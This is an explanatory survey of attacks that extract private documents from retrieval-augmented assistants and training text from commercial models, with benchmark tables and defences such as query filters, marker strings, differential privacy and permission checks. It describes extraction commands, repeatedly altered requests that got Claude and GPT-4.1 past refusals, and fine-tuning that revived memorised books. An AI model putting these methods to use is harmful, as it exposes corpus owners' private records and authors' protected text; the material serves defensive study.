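|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 60.9% | 67.2% |
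| Random targets in embedding space | 56.9% | 71.8% |
| CopyBreak, the revised RAG-Thief | 26.5% | 27.7% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 25.1% |
| Random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 12.4% |

DGEA's careful choice of targets helped little. An attack that aimed at random Wikipedia embeddings did almost as well, and did better than DGEA once the questions had to differ from one another. Random sentences written by a language model did worst, because the model writes similar sentences when it receives the same instruction every time.

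These percentages describe only what the retriever fetched. The attacks with an explicit command also made the generator reproduce the passages closely, while IKEA mostly produced paraphrases. The difference was extreme on a Vietnamese medical corpus, where the word-overlap score was 99% for DGEA and 2% for IKEA. An attacker who needs exact records would gain little from IKEA, although its ordinary questions are harder for an operator to detect.

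#### When the attacker doesn't know the embedding model

Qi and colleagues tested every combination of three embedding models for the attacker and the retriever. DGEA did well only when both used the same model. CopyBreak and IKEA, which use natural-language questions, did about equally well in all combinations, because any good embedding model places a sentence near others with a similar meaning.

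Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they changed the retriever's embedding model, DGEA's efficiency on the medical corpus fell from 41% to 15%, while IKEA's rose from 87% to 91%. A high score for DGEA therefore depends on the attacker knowing or correctly guessing the retriever's embedding model.

#### How the operator stores the documents

The format of the corpus also affects how much private information attackers can extract. Qi and colleagues compared whole records, fixed-length pieces and short statements of the form "entity, relation, entity", which some systems use to build a graph of facts. Fixed-length pieces gave attackers the least private information per token because they break up records and repeat text where they overlap. The short statements gave them the most because they contain only the facts.

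### Which models repeat what they receive

In the benchmark, the closed models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini repeated retrieved text more readily than the open models Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the closed models being better at following instructions. But the open models were small, so the comparison can't separate the effect of openness from that of size.

Zhang and colleagues tested newer and larger models and found that the outcome depended on the wording of the command, so one failed command doesn't show that a model is safe. With the command from Zeng and colleagues' attack, GPT-5.1 repeated passages for 85% to 100% of the questions, depending on the corpus, while DeepSeek V3, a large open model, did so for at most 14%. With RAG-Thief's command, DeepSeek V3 repeated passages at least 97% of the time and GPT-5.1 at most 21%.

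Models that scored higher on a test of instruction-following tended to comply more. The correlation was 0.58, so these scores account for about a third of the variation in compliance. Systems whose answers kept more closely to the retrieved documents, as operators want, also tended to leak more.

An attacker can also combine the questions from one attack with the command from another. On a corpus of scientific abstracts with Qwen3 8B, the questions from *Pirates of the RAG* produced 56.3% leakage with their original command and 63.2% with RAG-Thief's command. RAG-Thief's own questions produced 46.8%.

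A rewriter, a common addition to retrieval systems that rephrases a user's question in several ways before the search, increased the average reach of the attacks. It helped badly designed questions most. A reranker, which sorts the fetched passages by relevance, made almost no difference.

### Why the rankings disagree

The next table compares four studies' results on systems without defenses. Each figure is a share of the passages an attack could have obtained with its questions, but the studies count success differently. Qi and colleagues count distinct passages that the retriever fetched, and Wang and colleagues count only those fetched for answers that weren't refusals. The other two studies count passages that appeared in the answers.

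| Attack | Qi and colleagues, four corpora | Wang and colleagues, medical, Llama 3.1 8B | Lyu and colleagues, medical, Llama 2 7B | Zhang and colleagues, medical, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' fixed questions | – | – | 14% | 36% |
| RAG-Thief or CopyBreak | 27% | 29% | 42% | 6% |
| *Pirates of the RAG* | – | 19% | 59% | 44% |
| DGEA | 61% | 41% | 37% | 12% |
| IKEA | 25% | 87% | – | 14% |
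| ALDEN | – | – | 77% | – |

No attack does well in every evaluation. IKEA and ALDEN each score highest in the paper that introduced it, but the two benchmarks rank IKEA well below the leaders. Zhang and colleagues added a command to IKEA to make it comparable with the other attacks, so they didn't test it in its original form. Their retriever also discards passages that aren't similar enough to the question, which probably explains much of DGEA's low score. Lyu and colleagues list DGEA as GEA and may have used a simpler version.

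Because the four studies disagree, they don't establish a best attack or a typical leakage rate for retrieval systems. But each found at least one attack that retrieved new passages in more than 40% of the available places, so the basic weakness doesn't depend on one laboratory's setup.

### Finding out what the corpus contains without extracting it

An attacker can learn about a corpus without obtaining any of its text, and the mildest case is learning its subject. Wang and colleagues asked a retrieval system and an ordinary language model general questions from 20 random Wikipedia categories, then compared the answers. Retrieved documents shift the answers towards the subject of the corpus, so the differences reveal it. The method identified the subjects of the medical, Harry Potter and Pokémon corpora closely enough for the IKEA attack to work almost as well as when the attacker already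 knew them.

Membership inference tests whether a particular document is in the corpus. *Riddle Me This!* (2025), by Ali Naseh and colleagues, proposes such an attack, which Lyu and colleagues describe as interrogation in natural language. To check for a support ticket, an attacker could ask which part the technician replaced and what the customer reported afterwards. If the assistant repeatedly gives correct details that would be hard to guess, the ticket is probably in the corpus.

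A correct answer may also come from another document with the same facts or from the model's training data. A careful test therefore compares the results with results for similar documents known to be absent from the corpus, much like the matched comparison for training data. A wrong answer is also inconclusive, because the retriever may have fetched other passages.

The attacker has to repeat the membership inference test for every candidate document and can't use it to discover unknown ones. The method also has legitimate uses, such as letting a publisher check whether a company has indexed its articles without permission.

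### How retrieval changes the risk to training data

Zeng and colleagues found that adding a retrieval corpus makes a model less likely to reveal its training data, though it can still do so. A likely reason is that the model bases its answer on the retrieved passages, so it continues memorised text less often.

This is a bad trade for the retailer, because the reduction mainly benefits people whose texts are in the model provider's training data, while the passages that replace those texts in the answers come from the retailer's own archive.

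### How closely the experiments resemble real systems

Researchers can't publish experiments on real patients' files, so they use public data instead. Some of it may have been in the language models' training data; the Enron emails, for example, have appeared in common training collections. That makes it harder to tell how much of an answer came from the retrieval corpus, particularly when the attack collects paraphrases. Wang and colleagues addressed this by testing IKEA on BBC articles from June 2025, which were newer than the training data of the model that wrote the answers. IKEA's efficiency on these articles was 59%, lower than on the medical corpus but similar to the Pokémon result.

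Several of the corpora are small. Cohen and colleagues originally tested DGEA on 1,000 medical dialogues with a retriever that returned 20 passages per question, so 50 perfectly chosen questions could have fetched the whole collection. A small company's manuals might be about that size, but a large company's ticket archive would be larger.

The experiments also let attackers ask as many questions as the design calls for, at any speed. Zhang and colleagues kept to 200 in most tests, partly because a longer series might alert a real operator. Someone with several accounts and a few weeks could easily ask that many. Time is a bigger obstacle to copying a large archive. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, one round of an automated attack took 20 to 26 seconds, so the 115,000 questions for the Enron emails would take about a month if asked one after another.

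Most importantly, every user in these experiments has the same access. The retriever searches the whole corpus for everyone, and the studies generally count each extracted passage as a loss, whether it holds a diagnosis or a public fact. In a real company, employees may be allowed to read only some documents, and a retailer wants customers to see its warranty terms. If the retriever searches only the documents a user may read, these attacks cannot fetch the rest, whatever the attacker asks. The measured rates therefore apply to an unprotected system that puts secret and public documents in one index and relies on the language model to withhold the secret ones. Simple filters stop many of the attacks that use an explicit command.

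## Controlled experiments: protecting a retrieval corpus

An operator can try to stop extraction before the retriever runs, during retrieval, while the model writes its answer, or by changing the corpus itself. In their KDD 2026 benchmark, Qi and colleagues tested four common defences against the same six attacks.

### Before retrieval: refusing suspicious questions

The first defence has a language model judge whether the sender of each message is trying to extract documents. If it judges so, the system rejects the message before it reaches the retriever. In the benchmark, this stopped most questions from the five attacks that include a command to repeat the retrieved text. It failed against IKEA because that attack asks ordinary questions that contain nothing suspicious.

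A filter can also let through attacks that do use a command. *SNAPRAG* (2026) tested a new extraction attack on five systems protected by Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose safety filter from Meta. The filter checked each question together with the retrieved passages before the model answered. On one system, it blocked 40.8% of the attack's questions, but the attack still recovered 50.7% of the corpus, compared with 68.5% without the filter. On two others, the filter reduced recovery by less than one percentage point. A filter built to stop extraction might do better, but an attacker can tolerate many refusals because each one blocks only a single question.

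### During retrieval: similarity thresholds

A basic retriever always returns the nearest passages, even if none is close to the question. A similarity threshold makes it discard passages that score too low. This mainly weakens attacks whose questions look nothing like a customer's. On the medical corpus, the passages that DGEA's gibberish questions retrieved mostly had similarity scores of around 0.2, compared with around 0.4 for CopyBreak and IKEA.

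The table gives retrieval effectiveness, averaged over the benchmark's four corpora. In the last column, the attacker also made each question different from the earlier ones.

| Attack | No defence | Threshold | Threshold, more varied questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% | 30.4% |
| Random targets in embedding space | 56.9% | 28.7% | 36.8% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% | 36.5% |
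| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% | 7.7% |

IKEA's score is the number of distinct relevant passages fetched divided by the total number fetched. A threshold reduces both numbers, so the increase in the score doesn't mean the attacker obtained more documents.

Suppose 100 questions fetch 400 passages, of which 98 are distinct, for a score of 24.5%. If a threshold cuts the total to 240 and the distinct passages to 75, the score rises to 31.3% even though the attacker gets 23 fewer distinct passages. The score rises because most of the discarded passages were repeats. DGEA's score fell by about 60%. Since the total can only have shrunk too, the number of distinct passages fell by at least that much, so the score understates the protection against DGEA.

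Raising the threshold to 0.5 or 0.7 reduced the success of nearly every attack to almost zero, but it also made the retriever miss many passages needed to answer genuine questions. A customer who described a cracked screen in unusual words might get no answer.

### During writing: instructions, summaries and markers

The benchmark's other two defences change what the model does with the passages. One adds a standing instruction not to reveal raw or private information from them. The instruction reduced copying and made most attacks succeed less often, but again it had less effect on IKEA.

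The other defence tells the model to summarise the passages and include only what the question requires. It reduced copying under every attack. On the Vietnamese medical corpus, the word overlap between DGEA's answers and the retrieved passages fell from 99% to 13%. But a summary can still contain the facts. For example, a one-line summary of a support ticket may include the customer's name and complaint. The defence was also less effective in other studies, where attackers still recovered 67% or 87% of the passages they could recover without it. Both defences rely on the model following the operator's instruction rather than the attacker's, although the two arrive in the same input.

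*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't depend on the model refusing extraction requests. The system inserts meaningless marker strings into the retrieved passages before the model reads them. A normal answer wouldn't include a marker, so if one appears, the model is probably copying the passages, and the system stops the answer before the user sees that part.

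An attacker who knows about the markers can try to keep them out of the answer. The system therefore runs the model a second time in parallel, with an added request to print the markers. If they are missing from that output, something in the user's message is probably suppressing them. The system caught 94% and 96% of attempts in two kinds of attack designed to avoid detection, compared with 52% and 23% without the second run.

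On three corpora of 500 passages each, this defence cut the average share of passages recovered to 4% of the undefended level. It raised a false alarm on at most 0.15% of ordinary questions and nearly doubled the computation. These are the best results among the defences that aim to stop copying. They apply to verbatim or nearly verbatim recovery, since Xie and colleagues counted a passage only if an answer closely matched it in wording and meaning.

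### Why ordinary questions are the hard case

Query filters, thresholds and markers all depend on some sign of abuse, such as a command, a strange query or copied wording. But a competitor could ask the electronics retailer's assistant how long the warranty lasts, what it excludes and which faults customers report most often, and the retailer built the assistant to answer such questions. Xie and colleagues point out that a legitimate answer and a leak can have the same meaning, because both come from the same passage and differ only in what the user intends. A filter that blocked every answer based on the documents would make the system useless.

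Xie and colleagues accept that some disclosure is inevitable and advise companies to keep trade secrets out of retrieval systems. Their defence doesn't cover fact-by-fact questioning, which they consider too inefficient for rebuilding a corpus. That is reasonable if the thief wants the original text, but less convincing if the thief wants the knowledge, since the copy built from the answers IKEA collected diagnosed illnesses almost as accurately as the original system.

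### Differential privacy for answers

Differential privacy limits what answers can reveal about a document, no matter how harmless the question looks. The guarantee has the same form as it does for training, except that the two datasets are corpora that differ in one document. The output is everything the user receives, rather than a trained model.

*Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) achieves this for a single answer with a voting scheme. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups, and the model proposes the next token from each group separately. The system then picks a winner with some added randomness, so no single passage can determine the result. To save privacy budget, it releases a token chosen by vote only where the passages would change what the model writes. At an $\varepsilon$ of about 10, the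 answers were better than those of the same model without retrieval.

*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an approach that uses fewer resources. The system privately selects a few keywords that recur in answers based on different passages, and the model writes the final answer from those keywords alone.

Both methods work best when several documents support the same answer. If a fact appears in only one document, strong differential privacy has to hide it, even when the customer needs it. The system can still reveal a fact that appears in hundreds of tickets. The guarantee therefore protects a person described in a single ticket better than it protects a company's archive as a whole.

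#### How repeated questions use up the budget

A guarantee for one answer says little about a hundred answers. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of how these systems account for privacy, explains that the limits add up:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_T$$

With $\varepsilon = 10$ per answer, 100 answers give a total $\varepsilon$ of 1,000, which rules out practically nothing. At this level, even the best general formula for combining the per-answer values reduces the total by less than 0.0001.

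An $\varepsilon$ of 10 gives weak protection even for a single answer, because one document's presence can make an outcome up to 22,000 times as likely. An attacker testing whether a document is in the corpus could in theory be right almost every time. Zhang found no argument in these papers that 10 is safe enough for real use, and concludes that the value reflects where the methods start to be useful.

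*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the total $\varepsilon$ by giving each document its own budget. A question uses up budget only for the documents relevant to it, and the system retires a document once its budget runs out. With this method, the system answered 100 questions with a total $\varepsilon$ of 10 and still did better than the model without retrieval. Adding up a separate budget for every answer required a total $\varepsilon$ of more than 1,000 to reach similar quality.

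They also tested a membership inference attack that asked 30 questions about each document. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.6 without protection and about 0.5 with it. The attack was weak even without protection, and Zhang notes that the guarantee would permit a score of almost 1. The drop is therefore an experimental result for one attack on one corpus, and the guarantee does not imply it.

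The drawback is that the most useful documents become unavailable first. In the main experiments, each document could be used for only one question. Zhang calculates that a document relevant to one question in a hundred has an even chance of being gone after about 70 questions. For a document relevant to a quarter of all questions, the figure is fewer than three. The retailer's warranty terms might be unavailable before the end of the first morning. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if a user repeats a question, only the first answer may be good. They suggest adding earlier answers to the corpus, which uses no further budget because those answers are already protected.

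The guarantee also depends on how the system is deployed. Most of these systems apply it to each document separately, so a customer with twenty tickets could face an $\varepsilon$ of 200 instead of 10. If the assistant displays the passages it used, as many do to cite sources, the guarantee no longer holds for those passages at any $\varepsilon$.

### Changing the corpus or the index

#### Synthetic substitutes

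An operator can keep the total privacy loss from growing with each question by applying differential privacy once, to create a substitute corpus. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) describes a system that groups similar documents and writes new text from each group with differential privacy. The retriever searches only the new text. As long as the system never consults the originals again, $\varepsilon$ stays the same for any number of questions, and the assistant can even display its sources. But users cannot retrieve any detail that the synthetic text omits. Wu and colleagues tried a different private generator and often got worse answers than with no retrieval, even at an $\varepsilon$ of 200. They think it imitated the general character of the documents without preserving the facts.

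*Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) proposed SAGE, a synthetic corpus without a formal guarantee. On two small corpora, Qi and colleagues found that it reduced the similarity between answers and documents to an average of 53%, a larger reduction than summaries or protective instructions achieved. They estimated that rewriting would cost $1.60 for 1,300 Pokémon entries and about $6,100 for 517,000 Enron emails, and that the emails would take more than ten days. They consider this impractical for large collections, but many companies could afford little more than a cent per email. The comparison didn't measure how well the rewritten text answers real questions, which is a bigger uncertainty than the cost.

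#### RAGFort

*RAGFort* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines two defences against bulk copying. The first sorts the documents into topics and trains a new embedding model that moves the topics further apart, so that an attacker can't easily use a passage on one topic to reach passages on another. The second uses two language models to write each answer. A draft model proposes tokens, and another, usually larger model replaces those that look uncertain or likely to reveal sensitive text.

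On average, RAGFort reduced the share of passages recovered by RAG-Thief and DGEA to 51% of its undefended level. The new index alone reduced it to 75%, and the paired models alone to 83%. When Xie and colleagues tested RAGFort on other corpora and partly different attacks, the figure was 60%. Li and colleagues say that accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in every test, but their results include a fall of 2.5 points on mathematics questions. The loss is small, but the protection is also limited, since RAG-Thief still recovered 28% of the medical passages from one protected system.

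#### Random projection

Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, change only the embeddings. The operator picks a secret matrix $R$ of random numbers and multiplies every embedding by it:

$$e' = R\,e, \qquad R_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1/k)$$

Here $k$ is the length of the new embedding, usually 100 in the tests. The operator applies the same matrix to each question. Multiplying by such a matrix roughly preserves the distances between embeddings, so the retriever still finds related passages but may not pick the same one as before. In a standard retrieval system, the chosen passages still enter the model's input word for word. The method therefore protects the corpus by changing which passages the retriever finds. It places no formal limit on what the model reveals about those passages.

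Yao and colleagues compared this with Koga and colleagues' voting method on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The first four rows below come from that comparison. The other rows use different corpora and measures of leakage and quality, so only the change within each row is meaningful. All figures are out of 100.

| Defence and test | Leakage without → with | Answer quality without → with |
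|---|---|---|
| Random projection, Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 2.1 | 97.3 → 95.4 |
| Private voting at $\varepsilon = 10$, Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 2.9 | 97.3 → 93.5 |
| Random projection, Llama 3 1B | 37.9 → 2.2 | 97.2 → 66.7 |
| Private voting at $\varepsilon = 10$, Llama 3 1B | 37.9 → 2.1 | 97.2 → 42.4 |
| RAGFort, medical, Qwen 14B | 57.2 → 28.0 | 68.2 → 66.6 |
| RAGFort, mathematics, Qwen 14B | 70.3 → 38.1 | 85.3 → 82.8 |
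| Markers, medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 73.4 → 2.4 | 51.7 → 51.5 |

Random projection preserved quality better than voting and was about as fast as an unprotected system, while voting took roughly 30 times as long per answer. But the loss in quality ranged from 2 points with one model to 30 with the other, so an operator would have to test random projection on the actual system before relying on it.

The method can protect data by making answers wrong. In one example, the researchers asked which of two film directors was born first. The unprotected system revealed that Aleksander Ford was born in 1908. The protected system got the order right but gave false dates for both directors, putting Ford's birth in 1923. Yao and colleagues count this as a successful defence, since it may also mislead the attacker, but it would also mislead an honest user who wanted the dates.

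The tests against attackers who adapt their questions are also hard to interpret. Random projection reduced the share of recovered passages from 60% to 3% against one such attack, but a model with no corpus scored 30%. That model may have learned some of the Wikipedia text during training, so the test doesn't measure only theft from the corpus.

### Retrieving only what the user may read

All these defences assume that the retriever searches the same corpus for everyone. The conventional alternative is to check permissions before retrieval. If $D_u$ is the set of documents that user $u$ may read, the system replaces $R(q, D)$ with $R(q, D_u)$. When a customer asks a question, the retriever then searches only the public manuals and that customer's own tickets.

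Checking a user's permissions before a document enters the model's input addresses the confused-deputy problem, in which someone without permission gets a more privileged program to act for them. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to workplace assistants that can read more than their users can, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. The check keeps other users' documents out of the model's input, provided that the permissions are correct and the index keeps up with changes and deletions. The protection therefore doesn't depend on whether the model follows its instructions, on a similarity score or on the number of questions.

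A permission check also doesn't reduce answer quality where users need only documents they may already read. Documents that should inform answers without being shown are harder to handle. Old tickets might help the retailer's assistant recognise a common fault, but no customer has the right to read another customer's ticket, so a strict permission check prevents the assistant from using them. Synthetic text and private answers are most useful here, because they aim to preserve what the tickets have in common without exposing any one of them.

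A permission check doesn't stop an authorised user from copying in bulk. A competitor can open a customer account and work through every manual, and a support agent who is allowed to read the whole ticket archive can have the assistant output it. Few defences address this. In the literature that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 of 64 attack papers but only 2 of 56 defence papers studied attacks with a target broader than a known record or question, such as an unknown corpus.

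### Query limits

Limiting the number of questions per account slows bulk copying, but it protects small corpora much less than large ones. Collecting the 517,000 Enron emails in the benchmark at five per question would take at least 103,400 questions. At 100 questions a day, that would take one account almost three years, but 50 accounts only about 21 days. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, an attacker recovered 97% of a medical corpus of 500 passages with 1,500 attempts, which would take one account 15 days under the same limit.

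Yao and colleagues assume that the operator blocks any question a user repeats more than ten times. This limit stops an attacker who keeps retrying one question, but not the automated attacks on whole corpora, which write a new question each time. Counting the different passages each account has received would measure copying more directly. Even then, the operator would have to distinguish attackers from employees who use the system heavily, and the count could miss an attacker who wants only one record, since getting it may take only one question.

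### Watermarks and planted records

Even if an owner can't prevent a corpus from being copied, they may be able to prove that it was. *Towards Copyright Protection for Knowledge Bases of Retrieval-augmented Language Models via Reasoning* (2025) considers an owner who suspects that someone else's assistant uses a stolen corpus and tests the assistant by asking it questions. Other researchers add watermarked documents to the corpus so that the owner can detect theft. These documents stay in the corpus, unlike the markers that Xie and colleagues insert for a single answer, so a thief who copies the whole corpus copies them too.

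The retailer could, for example, add a repair note for an accessory that doesn't exist, with an invented six-digit part number. If a competitor's assistant later gives that number when asked about the accessory, it is unlikely to have guessed it, since a random guess would be right once in a million times. The retailer should also ask the assistant about other invented accessories that were never in the corpus, to check whether it makes up part numbers in the same style.

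A match would show that the planted text reached the competitor, but not how. An employee might have copied the database, or an intruder might have broken in. The owner could narrow down the possibilities by giving different accounts different planted records. The owner also has to keep invented facts away from real customers, for instance by planting them on subjects that nobody asks about. But a thief who asks only ordinary questions might then never retrieve them.

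## Tests on commercial models: training data behind safeguards

Customers of a commercial model can't search its training data and usually can't see the probabilities it gives to each token. The standard test for open models is to have the model complete an unfinished training passage. This rarely works on commercial models because, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extracting books from production language models*, a model trained as a chat assistant tends not to continue a passage that breaks off.

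Providers try to stop their models from reproducing protected text. They train the model to refuse such requests, give it standing instructions, and run filters on the prompts and the answers. A test on a commercial service therefore measures the model and its safeguards together. If the test extracts no training text, the model may not have memorised any, or a safeguard may have blocked the output.

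### Checking a match without the training data

When Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2 in 2020, they searched the web by hand to check candidate texts. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* replaced this with an automatic search through nine terabytes of text, merged from several public web datasets. The researchers counted an output as training data if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with this collection. To choose that length, they looked for overlaps between news articles written after the datasets were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded repetitive strings such as blank space and lists of numbers.

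Automatic checking showed that the 2020 attack worked much better than anyone had been able to verify. The researchers ran it on nine open models and searched the models' actual training data for matches. They found between several hundred thousand and several million distinct 50-token sequences per model, compared with about 600 confirmed examples from GPT-2.

Researchers can also choose a book in advance and compare the model's output with their own copy. This lets them recognise matches thousands of words long, but only from books they chose to test.

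### ChatGPT in 2023

The model behind ChatGPT at the time, gpt-3.5-turbo, at first appeared to have memorised almost nothing. Then the researchers found a kind of prompt that made it stop writing in its chat style and produce text like an ordinary web page. It then produced training text 150 times as often as under earlier attacks. For $200 in queries, they recovered more than 10,000 verbatim training examples, and they estimated that more queries would yield over ten times as much.

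Such estimates are difficult because a model produces some memorised passages far more often than others. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If an attacker extracted 1,000 passages and then another 1,000, of which 200 were repeats, the same method would give a total of 1,000 × 1,000 / 200 = 5,000 memorised passages. But most of the repeats would be passages the model produces especially often, so the true total would be higher.

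The researchers found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days before publishing. Other people had noticed the odd behaviour in early August without realising that the model was reproducing training data. The attack didn't work on the other commercial models the researchers tried, and Ahmed and colleagues describe it as a weakness of earlier versions of ChatGPT.

Blocking one prompt doesn't remove the memorised text from the parameters. In a follow-up study published in 2025, researchers fine-tuned commercial models to make them complete text again. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers extracted memorised passages of at least 50 tokens this way.

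### Extracting whole books

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States. The researchers mostly chose books that the open model Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily.

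The researchers gave each model a few words from the start of a book and asked it to continue. They supplied no other text from the book. If the answer contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the short passage they expected, they kept asking for more. They stopped when the model refused, when it signalled the end of the book, or when they reached a limit on requests.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a program that sent randomly altered versions of the request until one succeeded.

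#### How they measured recall

A long output is rarely a perfect copy, so an exact comparison would fail at the first changed comma. But a loose comparison would count phrases that any novel might contain. Ahmed and colleagues therefore calculated near-verbatim recall in four steps:

1. A program finds the longest run of words that occurs in both the book and the output. It then repeats the search in the text before and after that run, which produces a list of exact matches in order.
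2. It joins neighbouring matches separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining matches if no more than ten words separate them, and discards anything shorter than 100 words.
4. It adds up the matching words that are left, $m$, and divides by the number of words in the book, $|B|$:

$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

Suppose the output matches 60 words of the book, gets one word wrong, matches 30 more, gets six wrong and then matches another 45. Step 2 joins the first two matches into one of 90 words. Step 3 joins that match to the third and keeps the result, which counts as 135 words because the wrong words aren't counted. If the output had diverged from the book after the first 90 words, the program would have discarded the whole passage.

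The 100-word minimum is more than twice the usual standard of 50 tokens. The strictness matters because nobody outside the companies knows what the training data contains, so the length of the match is the main evidence both that a passage was in the training data and that the model memorised it. The measure misses some real extraction, such as passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order.

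As a control, the researchers used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoff of all four models. None of the models could continue its opening. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that an old novel certainly absent from the training data would be a better control, but outsiders can't identify one. The control test also ended before the recall calculation, so it is weaker evidence for the results than the length of the matches.

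#### Results for the first Harry Potter novel

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Altered requests before it complied | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none needed | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none needed | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
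| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words |

An appendix to the paper gives slightly lower recall for the same runs (92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%), but this doesn't affect the conclusion. Even GPT-4.1's 4% amounts to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue.

Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and the researchers adjusted the settings for each model to get as much text as possible. Gemini's result, for example, comes from the best of nine combinations of two settings. Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare how much the models memorise.

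Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. Recall was 10% or less in 34 of the 45 combinations of book and model for which the paper lists detailed results. Claude reproduced almost all of three other books, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and about 70% of *The Hobbit*. But its recall was 0.8% for *The Da Vinci Code* and 0.1% for *Catch-22*. None of the four models got past the first step with *The Duchess War*, a romance by Courtney Milan.

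GPT-4.1's low figures understate what it had memorised. The model sometimes refused a request and then accepted the same one a few minutes later. When the researchers restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. They also extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* from the ChatGPT website, which they couldn't do reliably through the API, so the published figures may understate what an ordinary user of the website could extract.

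These results have come up in copyright disputes because they are evidence of what the models' parameters contain. Extraction is an impractical way to pirate a novel, since a run on Claude often cost more than $100.

#### How the providers responded

The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. On 29 November, the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, though they don't say that their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

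### Fine-tuning a commercial model

Providers also let customers fine-tune commercial models on their own examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through this service, and the open model DeepSeek V3.1 on another company's platform.

The researchers cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then fine-tuned the models to turn a summary back into the original excerpt, a task similar to what a commercial writing assistant might do, and gave them summaries of books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested 51 books by 32 other authors. In another experiment, they fine-tuned on some of an author's books and tested others by the same author. In total, they tested 81 books by 47 authors, all under copyright.

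The fine-tuned models reproduced long passages from some of these books. GPT-4o produced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* after being fine-tuned only on Murakami's work.

#### What the figure of 85 to 90% means

Liu and colleagues report that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90% of some books. Their measure is much looser than near-verbatim recall. They generated 100 outputs for every excerpt. After removing phrases already in the summary, they marked each word of the book that fell in a run of at least five words matching any output. The score is the share of the book's words they marked. A novel of 80,000 words has about 200 excerpts, so its score combines some 20,000 outputs.

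To measure how much of the score comes from chance matches, the researchers compared books with outputs generated for unrelated books. The average score was 11%. The fine-tuned models averaged 35% on other books by the same author and 49% on books by different authors, probably because the second group contains more bestsellers.

Only three books reached 85% with any model: *Coraline* and *Twilight* with GPT-4o, and *Sapiens* with Gemini. The evidence for these is strong, because runs of at least 50 words covered 69%, 44% and 42% of them, respectively. The evidence is weaker for the average book. In the experiment with different authors, 77% of the marked words were in runs of five to nine words. Less than 6% were in runs of 50 or more, which therefore covered only about 3% of the average book.

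Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on *The Da Vinci Code*. Ahmed and colleagues recovered none of the book, while Liu and colleagues, who fine-tuned the model, report a score of 48%. The longest run in any single output from the fine-tuned model was 59 words, so little of this text could have met Ahmed and colleagues' 100-word minimum. Much of the gap may therefore come from how the two studies count, although fine-tuning also changed the model.

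#### The control with synthetic text

Fine-tuning on Murakami can't have taught a model the wording of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, so the long matches must come from earlier training. This doesn't explain why fine-tuning brings them out. It might do so because the models learned to expand summaries, or because they were exposed to published novels.

Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on two other sets of texts and measuring how much of *The Handmaid's Tale* the models reproduced. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories, in the same format and under an invented author's name, barely increased the amount reproduced and produced almost no long matches, so the task alone was not enough. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on text the model saw in training reactivates its memory of other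 books.

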